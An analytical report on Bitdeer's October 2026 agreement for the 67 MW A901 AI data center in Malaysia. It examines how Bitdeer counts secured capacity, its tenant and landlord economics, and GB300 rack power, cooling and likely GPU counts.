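# Bitdeer's 67 MW Malaysian AI data center agreement of October 2026

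## The agreement and the company that signed it

In October 2026 Bitdeer AI signed a 10-year agreement to use A901, a 67-megawatt (MW) data center in Malaysia. Bitdeer AI rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. It is part of Bitdeer Technologies Group, a Nasdaq-listed company based in Singapore that earns most of its revenue by mining Bitcoin. Bitdeer says the deal raised its secured capacity to 273.5 MW across Malaysia, Norway and the United States.

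The contract is a data center services agreement under which another company operates the building and supplies space, electricity and cooling, and Bitdeer brings the computers. A901 is designed for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled cabinet (a "rack") that joins 72 AI chips into one system. Delivery starts in the first quarter of 2027 and should be complete in the second. These terms come from a promotional post that Bitdeer paid for, so they are the company's own account.

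Readers can't tell from that outline what Bitdeer will pay, whom it will pay, or who will use the machines. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Bitdeer (2026) also left out the rent and the landlord's name for an earlier 10-year lease in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, though it gave the site's size, expected handover date and planned number of Nvidia racks.

The A901 agreement runs for ten years, twice as long as the customer contract that Bitdeer (2026) announced in August for A102, a smaller Malaysian facility. If customers at A901 sign for periods similar to A102's, Bitdeer will need renewals or new customers for the second half of the term, and probably newer chips as well.

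Bitdeer counts A901 as its third site in Malaysia, after its campuses in Cyberjaya, a technology town south of Kuala Lumpur, and Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. At the end of July, Bitdeer had 2 MW running in Cyberjaya, 9.5 MW under construction there, and the 21.7 MW lease in Johor Bahru. In September it added 65.1 MW on the existing Johor campus, according to The Datatech Times' *Bitdeer AI adds 65MW Johor facility as AI cloud pipeline tops $7bn* (2026), an article based on the company's announcement. A901 alone is more than thirty times the size of everything Bitdeer was running in Malaysia that summer.

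Another agreement followed four days after A901, for a facility called A103. It covers 60 MW in Cyberjaya for 8 years and expands an existing campus, so the number of campuses stays at three. The facility is designed for liquid-cooled systems including Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the one in the GB300. Bitdeer expects the site to first receive power in the first quarter of 2028, about a year after deliveries begin at A901. That leaves little slack in the company's plans, because in August it set a target of delivering up to 350 MW of AI cloud capacity by the same quarter.

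### Chips, megawatts and two ways of renting them out

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. They are now used to train and run AI models because that work consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to split into pieces that a chip can do side by side. A large model needs many GPUs working together. Nvidia packs them so densely in its NVL72 racks that they need liquid cooling, because air can't remove enough heat.

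A901 is designed for Nvidia's GB300, which ties the building to the machines it will hold. The design suits the racks that Bitdeer plans to install in 2027, but it is less clear whether the halls will suit whatever Nvidia sells in 2032. That matters more to a tenant with a ten-year term than to one with a five-year term. Bitdeer has already faced this problem at its own sites. At Wenatchee, in Washington State, it removed its mining data center to make room for AI and now plans to change the new design to accommodate Nvidia's latest GPUs. In Knoxville, Tennessee, it redesigned the whole project because customers wanted larger installations.

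The industry measures data centers by power because power and cooling limit how many computers can run. A megawatt is a million watts, roughly what 500 electric kettles draw at once. It is a rate of energy use, so a 67 MW load running all day uses about 1,600 megawatt-hours of electricity.

A data center's capacity can be given as gross power, which is everything the site can draw, or as IT load, which is the part left for the computers after cooling and other overhead. The first two phases of Bitdeer's site at Tydal in Norway have 66.5 MW of gross power each, or 133 MW together, from which Bitdeer expects to supply 121 MW of IT load. The other 12 MW, about 9% of the total, goes to overhead. A building in the Malaysian heat would normally need a larger share for cooling than one at Tydal, which is cold for much of the year.

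The 67 MW at A901 is probably IT load. If it were gross power, only about 61 MW would reach the computers, even at Tydal's favorable ratio. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026) reported that Bitdeer said in November it had secured about 332 MW of AI cloud capacity, measured as IT load. The two October agreements had brought the running total to 333.5 MW, counting A901 at the full 67 MW. The two totals would be unlikely to be so close if A901's figure included much overhead.

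A company with a powered building can make money from it in two ways. In colocation, it rents out the powered and cooled space, and the tenant installs and runs its own computers. In AI cloud, the company owns or controls the chips and rents out computing on them, which customers use over a network. An AI cloud provider therefore has to acquire the chips first, keep them in use and replace them when customers want newer ones.

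Bitdeer sells both colocation and AI cloud, at very different prices. At Tydal it has a 16-year, $4.7 billion colocation lease with a company called Volta, whose end customer is a leading AI lab. Spread over 121 MW, that is about $2.4 million per megawatt per year. At A102 it has a five-year AI cloud contract for roughly half of a 9.5 MW facility. Bitdeer expects about $400 million from that contract, or about $17 million per megawatt per year, seven times the Tydal rate. These figures are revenue, not profit, and the A102 price has to cover the GPUs, which Bitdeer doesn't pay for at Tydal. Bitdeer cautions that contract value per megawatt varies with the service, the length of the contract and the site, so multiplying $17 million by 67 would not give a reliable value for A901.

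Under the October agreement, Bitdeer is the tenant at A901, whereas at Tydal it is the landlord. It is paying an operator for space and power so that it can sell AI cloud to its own customers. Its costs there will start with what the operator charges, and its income will depend on finding customers who want the computing. The Malaysian capacity may not all go to AI cloud in the strict sense, since Bitdeer describes A102 as able to offer both GPU cloud and "data hosting" from one site.

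### From Bitcoin mining to AI cloud

Bitdeer grew out of Bitmain, a Chinese maker of Bitcoin mining machines, and later split off from it, according to *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' rating of companies that rent out GPUs. Bitdeer's founder, Jihan Wu, had earlier co-founded Bitmain, and this background may matter under the US rules on who can obtain Nvidia's chips. The Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development's *6 A. Bitdeer Industrial Inc. Board Packet* (2025), about a Bitdeer factory for computer components and mining machines, lists the company's founding year as 2020 and its US head office as San Jose, California.

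Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger. Their computers try numbers until one finds a value that entitles its owner to add the block and receive coins. A miner's chances depend on how many guesses its machines make per second, and its largest running cost is electricity. The chips in these machines can only mine, so a miner that moves into AI has to buy new computers, but it can reuse its land, grid connections and experience of running large electrical sites.

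Mining still brings in most of Bitdeer's revenue. The company's seven business lines had the following revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and a year earlier.

| Line of business | What Bitdeer does | Q2 2026, $ million | Q2 2025, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-mining | Mines with its own machines at its own sites | 168.4 | 59.3 |
| Co-mining | Mines with its own machines at other companies' sites | 25.0 | none |
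| AI cloud | Rents out computing on GPUs | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| Membership hosting | Houses and runs mining machines for members | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Cloud hash rate | Sells customers the output of mining machines that Bitdeer runs | 3.7 | none |
| General hosting | Houses and runs other owners' mining machines for a fee | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| SEALMINER sales | Sells mining machines of its own design | 0.4 | 69.5 |

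The last row explains much of the first. A year earlier Bitdeer sold a large share of the mining machines it made, but in 2026 it kept nearly all of them for its own mining. Self-mining and co-mining together brought in about 85% of revenue in the second quarter, and AI cloud about 6%. AI cloud lost money even before head-office costs, since it took in $14.0 million and cost $16.3 million to provide.

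AI cloud revenue rose to $20.4 million in the third quarter, from $1.8 million a year before, EconoTimes reported. Mining grew as well, so AI cloud's share of total revenue stayed at about 6%. Bitdeer, which has promised to fill A901 with some of the most expensive computers on the market, had total revenue of $320.7 million and a net loss of $125.5 million that quarter.

Bitdeer entered the AI cloud business well before its recent growth. In March 2024 it finished installing a DGX H100 SuperPOD, a cluster of Nvidia GPUs one generation older than those in the GB300, and described itself as the first cloud platform in Asia to offer one (Bitdeer, 2024). The business then stayed small for more than a year. In October 2025 the company told investors that it was "expanding and accelerating" its AI strategy (Bitdeer, 2025). In January 2026 it announced the deployment of GB200 NVL72 systems, the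 immediate predecessors of the GB300 racks, and said it was already planning for the GB300.

There is little independent evidence of how well the service works. SemiAnalysis tested two nodes of the GB200 NVL72 system at Bitdeer's Malaysian site and published the results in April 2026. Its testers ran some training jobs successfully, but ran out of time before they could confirm that the fast links between the chips, which distinguish an NVL72 from a row of separate servers, were set up properly. Bitdeer had 4,328 GPUs deployed at the end of September, the same number as a month earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer's AI Cloud Backlog Reaches $2.9 Billion as GPU Run Rate Holds* (2026).

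Little of Bitdeer's electrical capacity outside Malaysia was ready for AI, which helps explain why the company rented a building there. At the end of July it listed 2,980 MW worldwide, including sites still in development, with about 33 MW of that in Malaysia. The largest operating site, with 563 MW at Rockdale in Texas, was mining Bitcoin while Bitdeer evaluated a conversion. Knoxville, with 86 MW, was due in the third quarter of 2027, and Wenatchee had no date. At Clarington in Ohio, the local utility had confirmed in 2025 that all 570 MW would be available by the end of September 2026, but by August 2026 Bitdeer no longer gave a date and warned that a neighboring company's lawsuit might affect the timing.

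A building that another company will hand over in the first half of 2027 is clearly attractive compared with those sites. Bitdeer has not given this as its reason for signing, but the explanation fits the dates and the way the company markets itself. Retainna Lin, who runs the AI cloud business, said of the A102 contract that Bitdeer had entered the competition later than other providers and delivered ahead of them.

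Bitdeer gets that speed by giving up control of the power and the building, which is what a Bitcoin miner is supposed to bring to AI. Michael Potter, the chief financial officer, told investors in August that the second-quarter results showed how Bitdeer gains from controlling every layer of the business, including the electricity supply, the buildings and the machines. That describes Tydal fairly well, but at A901 the operator will supply the power and the building, and Bitdeer will own at most the computers.

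## What counts as secured capacity

Bitdeer counts A901's 67 MW as secured capacity, which it defines as AI cloud capacity that it either owns or holds under a signed data center services agreement. The same total includes sites where Bitdeer owns the land, the building and the grid connection. Capacity can count as secured before the data center is finished, the GPUs are installed or any customer has booked it.

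Before an unfinished hall can earn anything, the site has to receive electrical power for the first time, which the industry calls energization. The operator has to install and test the power and cooling equipment until the building can accept computers, at which point it is ready for service. Bitdeer then has to install the GPUs and the network that joins them. Sales can happen at any point in this process. Bitdeer sold about half of A102 before the building had power, but it could also equip a hall and then fail to find a customer.

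Bitdeer has given inconsistent accounts of how closely it ties new capacity to sales. When it announced its 350 MW target in August, it told investors that it develops data center capacity "consistent with contracted demand." In the cautionary notes at the end of the same announcement, it described a policy of developing capacity "ahead of demand" and buying GPUs only against signed contracts. The second account fits the facts better, since Bitdeer had about 141 MW secured at the time and the contract it was announcing covered less than 5 MW. The policy makes some sense because a data hall takes a long time to arrange and idle chips are much more expensive than idle space. But it also means that secured capacity can increase substantially without any increase in sales.

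### The total, site by site

Bitdeer has given a size for each of its Malaysian facilities, so the Malaysian part of the 273.5 MW can be calculated. The rest is in Norway and the United States. The table also includes A103, the second October agreement.

| Facility | Place | MW | How Bitdeer holds it | Status or expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Cyberjaya site | Cyberjaya | 2 | Lease | Running |
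| A102 | Cyberjaya | 9.5 | Unclear | Under construction at the end of July |
| A201 | Johor Bahru | 21.7 | 10-year lease | Handover in the first quarter of 2027 |
| A202 | Johor | 65.1 | 10-year agreement | Announced in September 2026 |
| A901 | Third Malaysian site | 67 | 10-year services agreement | Delivery in the first half of 2027 |
| Remainder | Norway and the United States | 108.2 | Probably all owned | Probably all awaiting construction or conversion |
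| **Total after A901** | | **273.5** | | |
| A103 | Cyberjaya | 60 | 8-year agreement | First power in the first quarter of 2028 |
| **Total after A103** | | **333.5** | | |

A102 is in Cyberjaya, although w.media's *Bitdeer AI expects US$ 800 million revenue from Johor data center* places it in Johor. The site list in Bitdeer's second-quarter results has 9.5 MW under construction in Cyberjaya, exactly A102's size, and its only Johor entry is the 21.7 MW lease. The facility numbers also suggest Cyberjaya, since A103 is there while A201 and A202 are in Johor.

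The remainder is harder to assign to specific sites. The *AI Data Centers* page on Bitdeer AI's website lists 13 MW at Wenatchee and 86 MW in Tennessee (the Knoxville site). These total 99 MW, which would leave about 9 MW for Norway, but Bitdeer has no site that small there. It has 84 MW at Molde, where it mines Bitcoin, and three phases at Tydal of 66.5, 66.5 and 47 MW.

The total can't include the first two Tydal phases, because they will supply 121 MW to Volta, which is more than the whole remainder, and they are colocation rather than AI cloud. Molde is also unlikely to be included. Bitdeer had only begun to assess a conversion there in August, and 84 MW at Molde would leave too little for Knoxville. The Norwegian part is therefore probably the third phase at Tydal, which Bitdeer has set aside for colocation or AI cloud.

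Wenatchee, Knoxville and Tydal's third phase add up to 146 MW, about 38 MW more than the remainder. Overhead probably explains most of the difference, because Bitdeer gives the electrical capacity of these sites but counts its secured total in IT load. If Tydal's third phase needs the same 9% for overhead as the first two, about 43 MW of its 47 MW will reach the computers. The two American sites would then have to supply about 65 MW of IT load from 99 MW of electrical capacity, or two thirds. That is a poor ratio for new liquid-cooled halls, though a cautious designer might hold back that much power for hot days and equipment failures. Bitdeer may instead count only part of Knoxville, where it planned in January to convert just 37 MW. The American sites make up more than half of the remainder in either case.

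The remainder also depends on whether Bitdeer includes the 2 MW already running in Cyberjaya. That site is in a data center that Bitdeer leased to house GB200 systems, according to Blockspace's *Bitdeer monthly bitcoin production jumps 251% as hashrate hits 45.7 EH/s*. The table includes the 2 MW because it meets the definition of secured capacity. Without it, the remainder would be 110.2 MW.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026) gives the secured total in the November results as about 332 MW of IT load, less than 1% below October's 333.5 MW. Subtracting the small site's 2 MW from the October figure leaves 331.5 MW, which rounds to 332. Bitdeer may have counted the site in October and dropped it in November, but a minor revision elsewhere would explain the gap equally well.

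### How close Bitdeer is to 350 MW

Bitdeer set its 350 MW target on August 19, 2026, and signed three large agreements in Malaysia over about the next ten weeks. The Datatech Times put the total after the first, A202, at 206.5 MW. Subtracting A202's 65.1 MW leaves 141.4 MW, the amount Bitdeer held when it set the target.

| 2026 | Latest addition | Secured, MW | Share of the 350 MW target | Malaysian share of the secured total |
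|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | None | 141.4 | 40% | 23% |
| September | A202 | 206.5 | 59% | 48% |
| October | A901 | 273.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Four days after A901 | A103 | 333.5 | 95% | 68% |

The makeup of Bitdeer's secured capacity has changed as much as its size since August. At that time, more than three quarters of it was in Norway and the United States, almost certainly on sites that Bitdeer owns. Bitdeer has since added 192 MW, all in Malaysia, under agreements that run for eight or ten years. It still uses the same term for the portfolio, which has gone from mostly property to mostly contracts.

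The 95% figure also compares two different kinds of capacity. The 333.5 MW is capacity that Bitdeer owns or has signed for, while its 350 MW target is for capacity delivered by the first quarter of 2028. At the end of July, 2 MW was running, or 0.6% of the target. That percentage is too harsh a measure of progress, since nobody would expect the halls to be running a year and a half early.

A fairer test is to count only the capacity with an expected date comfortably within the deadline. A103 should first receive power in the final quarter of the target period, and a building isn't ready for computers as soon as it has power. Without A103, the total falls to 273.5 MW, or 78% of the target. Wenatchee has no expected date, and also excluding its 13 MW lowers the total to about 74%. Bitdeer wrote "up to 350MW" in the headline of its August announcement, which allows for a lower total, but set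 the target at 350 MW in the text without that qualification.

By August, Bitdeer had abandoned the fourth-quarter 2026 date for both of its American sites, Wenatchee and Tennessee, but its *AI Data Centers* page still lists it. Readers who rely on the website would expect 99 MW of American capacity about now, but none of it is close to ready.

After A103, 16.5 MW of the target remained unsecured, less than A201's capacity. Bitdeer could secure the rest with one more modest lease, so further progress depends almost entirely on finishing, powering and equipping the capacity it has already secured.

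### The data center services agreement

The agreements in Malaysia let Bitdeer add capacity without building anything. Bitdeer has disclosed little about the A901 contract beyond the basic division of work, so the details below describe usual industry terms, and the contract's may differ.

The operator first arranges the land, permits and grid connection, then builds the data center and installs the electrical and cooling equipment for the racks. It pays for this itself or borrows against the promise of its tenant, Bitdeer, to take the capacity for ten years. The operator hands over each hall when it passes its tests, and the tenant's fee normally starts around then. Bitdeer then installs and connects its racks and sells computing on them. For the rest of the term, the operator supplies electricity and coolant within agreed limits, while Bitdeer looks after the machines and the customers.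 When the term ends, Bitdeer removes its machines and the operator keeps the building.

Tenants usually pay a monthly price per kilowatt for the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. They also pay for the electricity they consume, often at the operator's own price. Under terms like these, Bitdeer would owe the full capacity fee for an empty hall and would save only on electricity. It would also bear any rise in Malaysian electricity prices, unless its customer contracts let it pass the increase on.

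The operator carries the risk that the building costs more than planned. Bitdeer carries the risks of the computing business: it may not find customers, a customer may stop paying, or the GPUs may lose their value before they have earned back their price. Both companies suffer if the building is late or loses power, but Bitdeer has more to lose.

As a rough illustration, suppose an operator charges about $2.4 million per megawatt a year, as Bitdeer does at Tydal. If a fault shut the hall for a day and the operator refunded that day's fee in full, Bitdeer would get back about $6,700 per megawatt. At the A102 price, the same megawatt would have earned about $46,000 from customers that day, so even a full refund would cover only a seventh of the lost sales. Similarly, if the hall is late and the fee hasn't started, Bitdeer pays no rent for the missing months, but it may already have bought GPUs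 that it has nowhere to install.

Ownership would give Bitdeer more control but tie up more of its money. At Wenatchee and Knoxville, Bitdeer could change its plans without a landlord's consent when the chips or the customers changed, but it had to accept the delay and pay for the new design. If AI cloud disappoints, Bitdeer can sell an owned site or use it for something else. A tenant at A901 would have to keep paying or, if the contract allows it, find someone to take over the hall.

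An ordinary commercial lease gives the tenant possession of a defined space, usually at a price per square meter, and the tenant arranges much of what happens inside. Under a services agreement, the provider mainly promises to supply a given number of kilowatts and enough cooling to remove the heat, and the floor area hardly matters to the tenant.

Bitdeer doesn't distinguish between the terms in its announcements, so a contract's label is a poor guide to what each party does. Bitdeer called the A201 contract a lease, and Lowenstein Sandler, the law firm that represented it, described its Tydal contract as a "colocation lease and services agreement."

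The contract's label doesn't determine its accounting either. Under the US accounting rules Bitdeer adopted at the start of 2026, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls a specific asset, such as a whole building or a hall. The tenant records a lease as a debt on its balance sheet, but only once the landlord makes the space available. Bitdeer's operating lease liabilities for the entire company were about $111 million at the end of June. A lease signed in October for a hall due in 2027 would not appear on the balance sheet until the handover, and a pure service contract might never appear as a debt. The balance sheet will therefore omit most of what Bitdeer took on this autumn, but investors can look in the notes for commitments that have not started.

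Bitdeer's AI cloud costs already look more like a tenant's than an owner's. They totaled $16.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, of which $4.0 million was depreciation and share-based pay and $12.3 million was running costs. Bitdeer said its costs had grown partly because of an "AI cloud service fee", which probably means payments for space in other companies' data centers and perhaps for other companies' chips. In self-mining, where Bitdeer owns the sites and the machines, depreciation and share-based pay made up nearly half of the cost, and electricity made up most of the rest.

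### Tydal, where Bitdeer is the landlord

Bitdeer's subsidiary Tydal Data Center AS signed the Tydal lease as landlord. The tenant is Volta Tydal AS, part of the AI infrastructure company Volta. The site is a former mining operation in central Norway. In March 2026 Bitdeer hired a Norwegian contractor, Data Center Installations AS, to turn it into an AI data center (Bitdeer, 2026). Comparing Tydal with A901 and with an owned AI cloud site such as Knoxville shows Bitdeer's role in each.

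| | Knoxville | A901 | Tydal, first two phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provides the building | Bitdeer | The operator | Bitdeer |
| Provides power and cooling | Bitdeer | The operator | Bitdeer |
| Provides the GPUs | Bitdeer | Bitdeer | Volta's side |
| Has to find users for the computing | Bitdeer | Bitdeer | Volta, which has a leading AI lab |

Bitdeer therefore has roughly the same role at A901 as Volta has at Tydal. The large difference is that Volta's end customer, the AI lab, was part of the Tydal deal when Bitdeer announced it, whereas Bitdeer signed for A901 without announcing a customer.

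Bitdeer is the landlord at Tydal, so it bears the construction risk, and the schedule has slipped. In March it expected to complete the whole 180 MW site as early as December 2026. By August it expected to complete the first phase in the fourth quarter of 2026, the second in the first quarter of 2027 and the third in the second half of 2027. A tenant in Malaysia does not pay for this sort of delay, but it still has to wait.

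The 16-year, $4.7 billion lease averages $294 million a year, which is the $2.4 million per megawatt used above. w.media's *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center* (2026) describes the contract as a modified gross lease, in which the rent covers some running costs and the tenant pays the others separately. How much of the $2.4 million Bitdeer keeps depends partly on which costs the rent covers.

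Electricity is the main cost to watch. Bitdeer paid an average of $44 per megawatt-hour across all its sites in the second quarter. At that price, the electricity to run one megawatt of computers at Tydal for a year, with its share of the overhead, would cost about $420,000. If the rent had to cover this cost, electricity would take about a sixth of Bitdeer's income from the site. Bitdeer has contracts to buy power in Norway, on which it recorded a $13 million gain that quarter, but some of that power may be for mining.

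Volta can extend the lease once, for eight years, which would bring the total to about $8 billion over 24 years. The extension is thus worth $3.3 billion, or $3.4 million per megawatt a year, 40% more than the average for the first 16 years. The simplest explanation is that the rent rises every year. A steady annual increase of just under 3% fits both totals. The rent would then start at about $1.9 million per megawatt a year and pass $2.4 million around the ninth year, so Bitdeer's income from Tydal would be well below $294 million a year at first. The parties may instead have agreed a separate price for the extension, in which case the early rent could be closer to the average.

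Tydal's price also allows a rough estimate of what Bitdeer may have promised to pay in Malaysia. At $2.4 million per megawatt a year, A901 would cost about $160 million a year, or $1.6 billion over ten years. A202, A901 and A103 together would cost about $470 million a year, far more than Bitdeer will collect from Volta. The actual prices may well be lower. Construction and electricity costs differ between Norway and Malaysia, as does the split of running costs between landlord and tenant. But prices would have to be about 40% lower for the rent from Tydal to cover the fees for the three Malaysian halls.

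Most of the contracted income in Bitdeer's landlord business comes from one tenant, Volta, so the business depends heavily on Volta's ability to pay. It is still safer than Bitdeer's position at A901, where Bitdeer will owe the operator a fee even if demand for computing falls. In that case, Volta will still owe Bitdeer rent at Tydal.

### Hard cases

Capacity can count as secured even when a site has no working data center. At Wenatchee, the mining data center is gone and Bitdeer is still seeking a building permit for its replacement, so the site has an electricity supply but nothing to use it. Its capacity still meets the definition, as does that of the running hall in Cyberjaya, because Bitdeer owns the site and intends it for AI cloud. Bitdeer lists Wenatchee's 13 MW under "online electrical capacity," where "online" can only refer to the power supply.

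Ownership alone can't be enough, however. Rockdale, the 563 MW Texas site that Bitdeer may convert to AI, is bigger than the entire secured total, so Bitdeer must be leaving it out. It must be leaving out Molde too. Bitdeer seems to count a site only if it has also decided to use it for AI cloud. It listed the planned use of Wenatchee and Knoxville as "Crypto to AI Cloud," while Rockdale was under evaluation and Molde was in early assessment.

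The further test leaves much to management's discretion. If Bitdeer decided to convert all of Rockdale to AI cloud, it could more than double its secured capacity without signing a contract or starting construction. It has not done so, and the growth since August has come from signed agreements, which are better evidence than a change of plan. Anyone following the total would still do well to check whether the next increase comes from a new building or from reclassifying an existing one.

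Power and land don't qualify a site either. At Clarington, Ohio, Bitdeer has 570 MW under contract with the local utility. At Weathersfield, also in Ohio, it owns 41.8 acres and has an agreement to extend a transmission line for a 300 MW site, which it hopes to energize at the end of 2028. The total includes neither site. Excluding them is sensible, since a neighbor's lawsuit affects the Clarington supply and Weathersfield would miss the target date. But "secured" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, where a signed contract for electricity would count.

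The 273.5 MW also excludes the capacity with the firmest income, Volta's 121 MW at Tydal, because Bitdeer is renting out space there instead of selling computing. That exclusion is correct for a measure of AI cloud, but it leaves Bitdeer's largest contracted AI site out of a secured total that includes halls for which Bitdeer has announced no customer.

A901 is one of those halls. It fully meets the definition and, unlike Wenatchee, has a delivery date. However, Bitdeer depends on the unnamed operator to deliver it. If the operator couldn't finish the building or get enough power to it, Bitdeer would have a legal claim instead of the 67 MW it expected. If the operator does deliver but customers don't come, Bitdeer will be worse off than with an empty site of its own. Wenatchee ties up Bitdeer's money while it stands idle, but Bitdeer pays no rent there, whereas it would owe monthly payments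 for A901 until 2037.

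## What 67 megawatts can hold

Those payments buy Bitdeer electricity and cooling, so the number of computers A901 can hold depends on how much power each one needs. Bitdeer hasn't published a GPU count for the site, but the rack count it published for A201, its smaller leased hall in Johor Bahru, suggests that A901 could hold about 395 racks with some 28,400 GPUs.

### Inside a GB300 NVL72

The GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the operating system and feed data to the GPUs. Lenovo says its version has 18 compute trays, 9 switch trays and six or eight power shelves, all connected through a cable assembly at the back. Each compute tray therefore holds four GPUs and two CPUs, the same arrangement that Nvidia's *Hardware* guide gives for the earlier GB200 rack.

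The switch trays carry NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection between GPUs, which lets all 72 exchange data directly. NVLink can move 130 terabytes per second across the rack, or 1.8 terabytes per GPU, counting traffic in both directions. Data bound for another rack leaves through a network adapter, which Nvidia rates at 800 gigabits per second, or 0.1 terabytes, each way. NVLink is therefore about nine times as fast in each direction, so engineers try to keep the parts of a job that exchange the most data inside one rack.

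Large models need fast links between GPUs because they don't fit on one chip. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB300 'Blackwell Ultra' AI GPU*, and the whole rack has about 20 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. That is too much for a single GPU but only about 5% of the rack's memory, which leaves plenty of room for many users' working data. The GPUs that share a model have to swap partial results constantly, and with slow links they would spend much of their time waiting. So it matters that SemiAnalysis couldn't confirm the setup of these links on Bitdeer's GB200 system.

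Nvidia's product pages don't list the rack's power draw. At TweakTown's figure of 1.4 kW per GPU, the GPUs alone use 101 kW. The CPUs, memory, switches and power conversion losses probably bring the whole rack to around 140 kW at full load, about as much as 70 electric kettles running at once.

Almost all of that electricity turns into heat. Fans would have to push nearly 8 cubic meters of air through the cabinet every second to remove 140 kW, assuming the air warms by 15°C, and the trays leave hardly any room for it. Water that warms by the same amount could remove the same heat at a little over 2 liters per second, since it absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as an equal volume of air. Pumps therefore send coolant through metal plates directly on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to the building's own water loop, which releases it outdoors.

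Nvidia describes the rack as fully liquid-cooled, while Lenovo describes a mix of liquid and air. Nvidia also specifies a mix in its reference design for the GB200. If a tenth of the heat from 395 racks escaped into the room, it would amount to about 5.5 MW, and the operator would need a large air-conditioning system as well as the liquid-cooling pipes.

### Why an ordinary cloud hall can't take these racks

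A conventional cloud data center might supply 10 kW to each cabinet and cool it with chilled air. One GB300 rack would use as much power as 14 of those cabinets. An operator installing a few hundred of these racks would have to run much heavier cables to each position, add pumps and pipework, and check that the floor could bear the weight. Most of the floor would be empty, because the racks would use all the building's power long before they filled its space.

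In an ordinary cabinet, each server draws alternating current from a power strip and converts it to direct current with its own power supply. In an NVL72, power shelves convert the current for the whole rack and feed it to the trays through a thick copper bar called a bus bar.

Nvidia also sells less demanding systems for older buildings. Its *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes DGX B300 systems in standard racks with conventional power supplies, at about 56 kW per rack. Another version of the design offers the same approach for "legacy" data centers that can't accommodate a bus bar. Each rack holds four servers with eight GPUs apiece. A customer can still run large jobs, but NVLink joins only eight GPUs at a time instead of 72. The 56 kW is still more than five times what the conventional hall was built to supply per rack.

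The power draw also swings sharply during training, because thousands of GPUs calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results. Nvidia put energy storage into the GB300's power supplies to smooth these swings. It also added software that can keep the GPUs drawing power after a job stops and then reduce the draw gradually. This deliberately wastes some electricity, but without these measures, demand from a site like A901 could suddenly drop by tens of megawatts on the local grid.

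All this makes a purpose-built hall more valuable to Bitdeer than the same 67 MW in a converted office park or an old mining shed. It also limits Bitdeer's other uses for the hall, because few tenants other than AI companies need 140 kW in one cabinet.

### From megawatts to GPUs

Bitdeer plans to put 128 GB300 racks into A201's 21.7 MW of IT load, or about 170 kW per rack, excluding the building's cooling plant. At the same power per rack, A901's 67 MW would support about 395 racks, or about 28,400 GPUs at 72 per rack.

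The 170 kW is well above the 140 kW the rack itself draws. Some of the difference goes to network switches between racks, storage and management servers. Adding 10% to the rack's own draw for this equipment gives 154 kW, and A901 could then hold 435 racks. The remaining 16 kW per rack is probably headroom, which designers leave for peaks, equipment failures and rows that don't divide evenly.

A201's ratio appears normal by Nvidia's planning figures. For the GB200, Nvidia allows 1.2 MW for each standard block of eight racks, or 150 kW per rack. Each GB300 GPU draws about 0.2 kW more than a GB200 GPU, which adds 14 kW per rack and brings the allowance to 164 kW. A201's 128 racks also make exactly 16 blocks, so its designers may well have started from Nvidia's plan.

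| Assumption | kW per rack | Racks at A901 | GPUs at A901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ratio as A201 | 170 | 395 | 28,400 |
| Nvidia's GB200 allowance, adjusted for the GB300 | 164 | 407 | 29,300 |
| Rack's own draw plus 10% | 154 | 435 | 31,300 |
| Same ratio as A201, if 67 MW is gross power | 170 | 359 | 25,800 |

The last row assumes the same overhead as at Tydal.

None of these counts comes from Bitdeer, and the first is the best guess only because it is based on the company's plan for a similar building with the same racks. The true number could also be higher. Nvidia markets a set of design and control methods called DSX MaxLPS that it says can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same site power. Such methods work partly because racks seldom all peak at once. At the full 40%, A901 would hold nearly 40,000 GPUs, but the operator would need the floor space and cooling connections for them,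 and the actual gain may be smaller because 40% is Nvidia's stated maximum.

To fill A901, Bitdeer would have to install more than six times its existing fleet of 4,328 GPUs in about half a year. EconoTimes reported in October that the company had procured more than 100 GPU racks. Even about 120 racks would be fewer than A201 alone needs and less than a third of what A901 would need.

### How long a large training run would take

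One way to judge a cluster of this size is by how quickly it could train a leading AI model. Researchers measure training by the number of additions and multiplications it requires. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

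The rack's speed depends on the number format. Training increasingly uses FP8, which stores each number in eight bits, making calculations faster but less precise. Nvidia lists 720 petaflops (720 × 10^15 operations per second) per rack in FP8. Tom's Hardware gives half that, 360 petaflops, for training.

The likely cause of the disagreement is sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the rated speed by skipping numbers that developers have set to zero. Training rarely uses it. Nvidia labels its 720 figure "without sparsity" on one of its product pages, but that seems inconsistent with its other numbers. It lists 1,080 petaflops without sparsity in the four-bit format FP4 and says this is 1.5 times the previous generation's speed. The previous rack therefore reached 720 in FP4 and 360 in FP8, which usually runs at half the speed of FP4. If the new rack reached 720 in FP8, it would be twice as fast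 as the previous rack in that format, and Nvidia would surely advertise it, so 360 is the cautious choice.

No training run reaches the rated speed, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. A well-run job might achieve 35%. (Bitdeer's reported "utilization rate," which was 95% in September, is a different measure: the share of its GPUs that orders cover.) The time for 10^26 operations on all 395 racks is then:

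10^26 ÷ (395 × 3.6 × 10^17 × 0.35) ≈ 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

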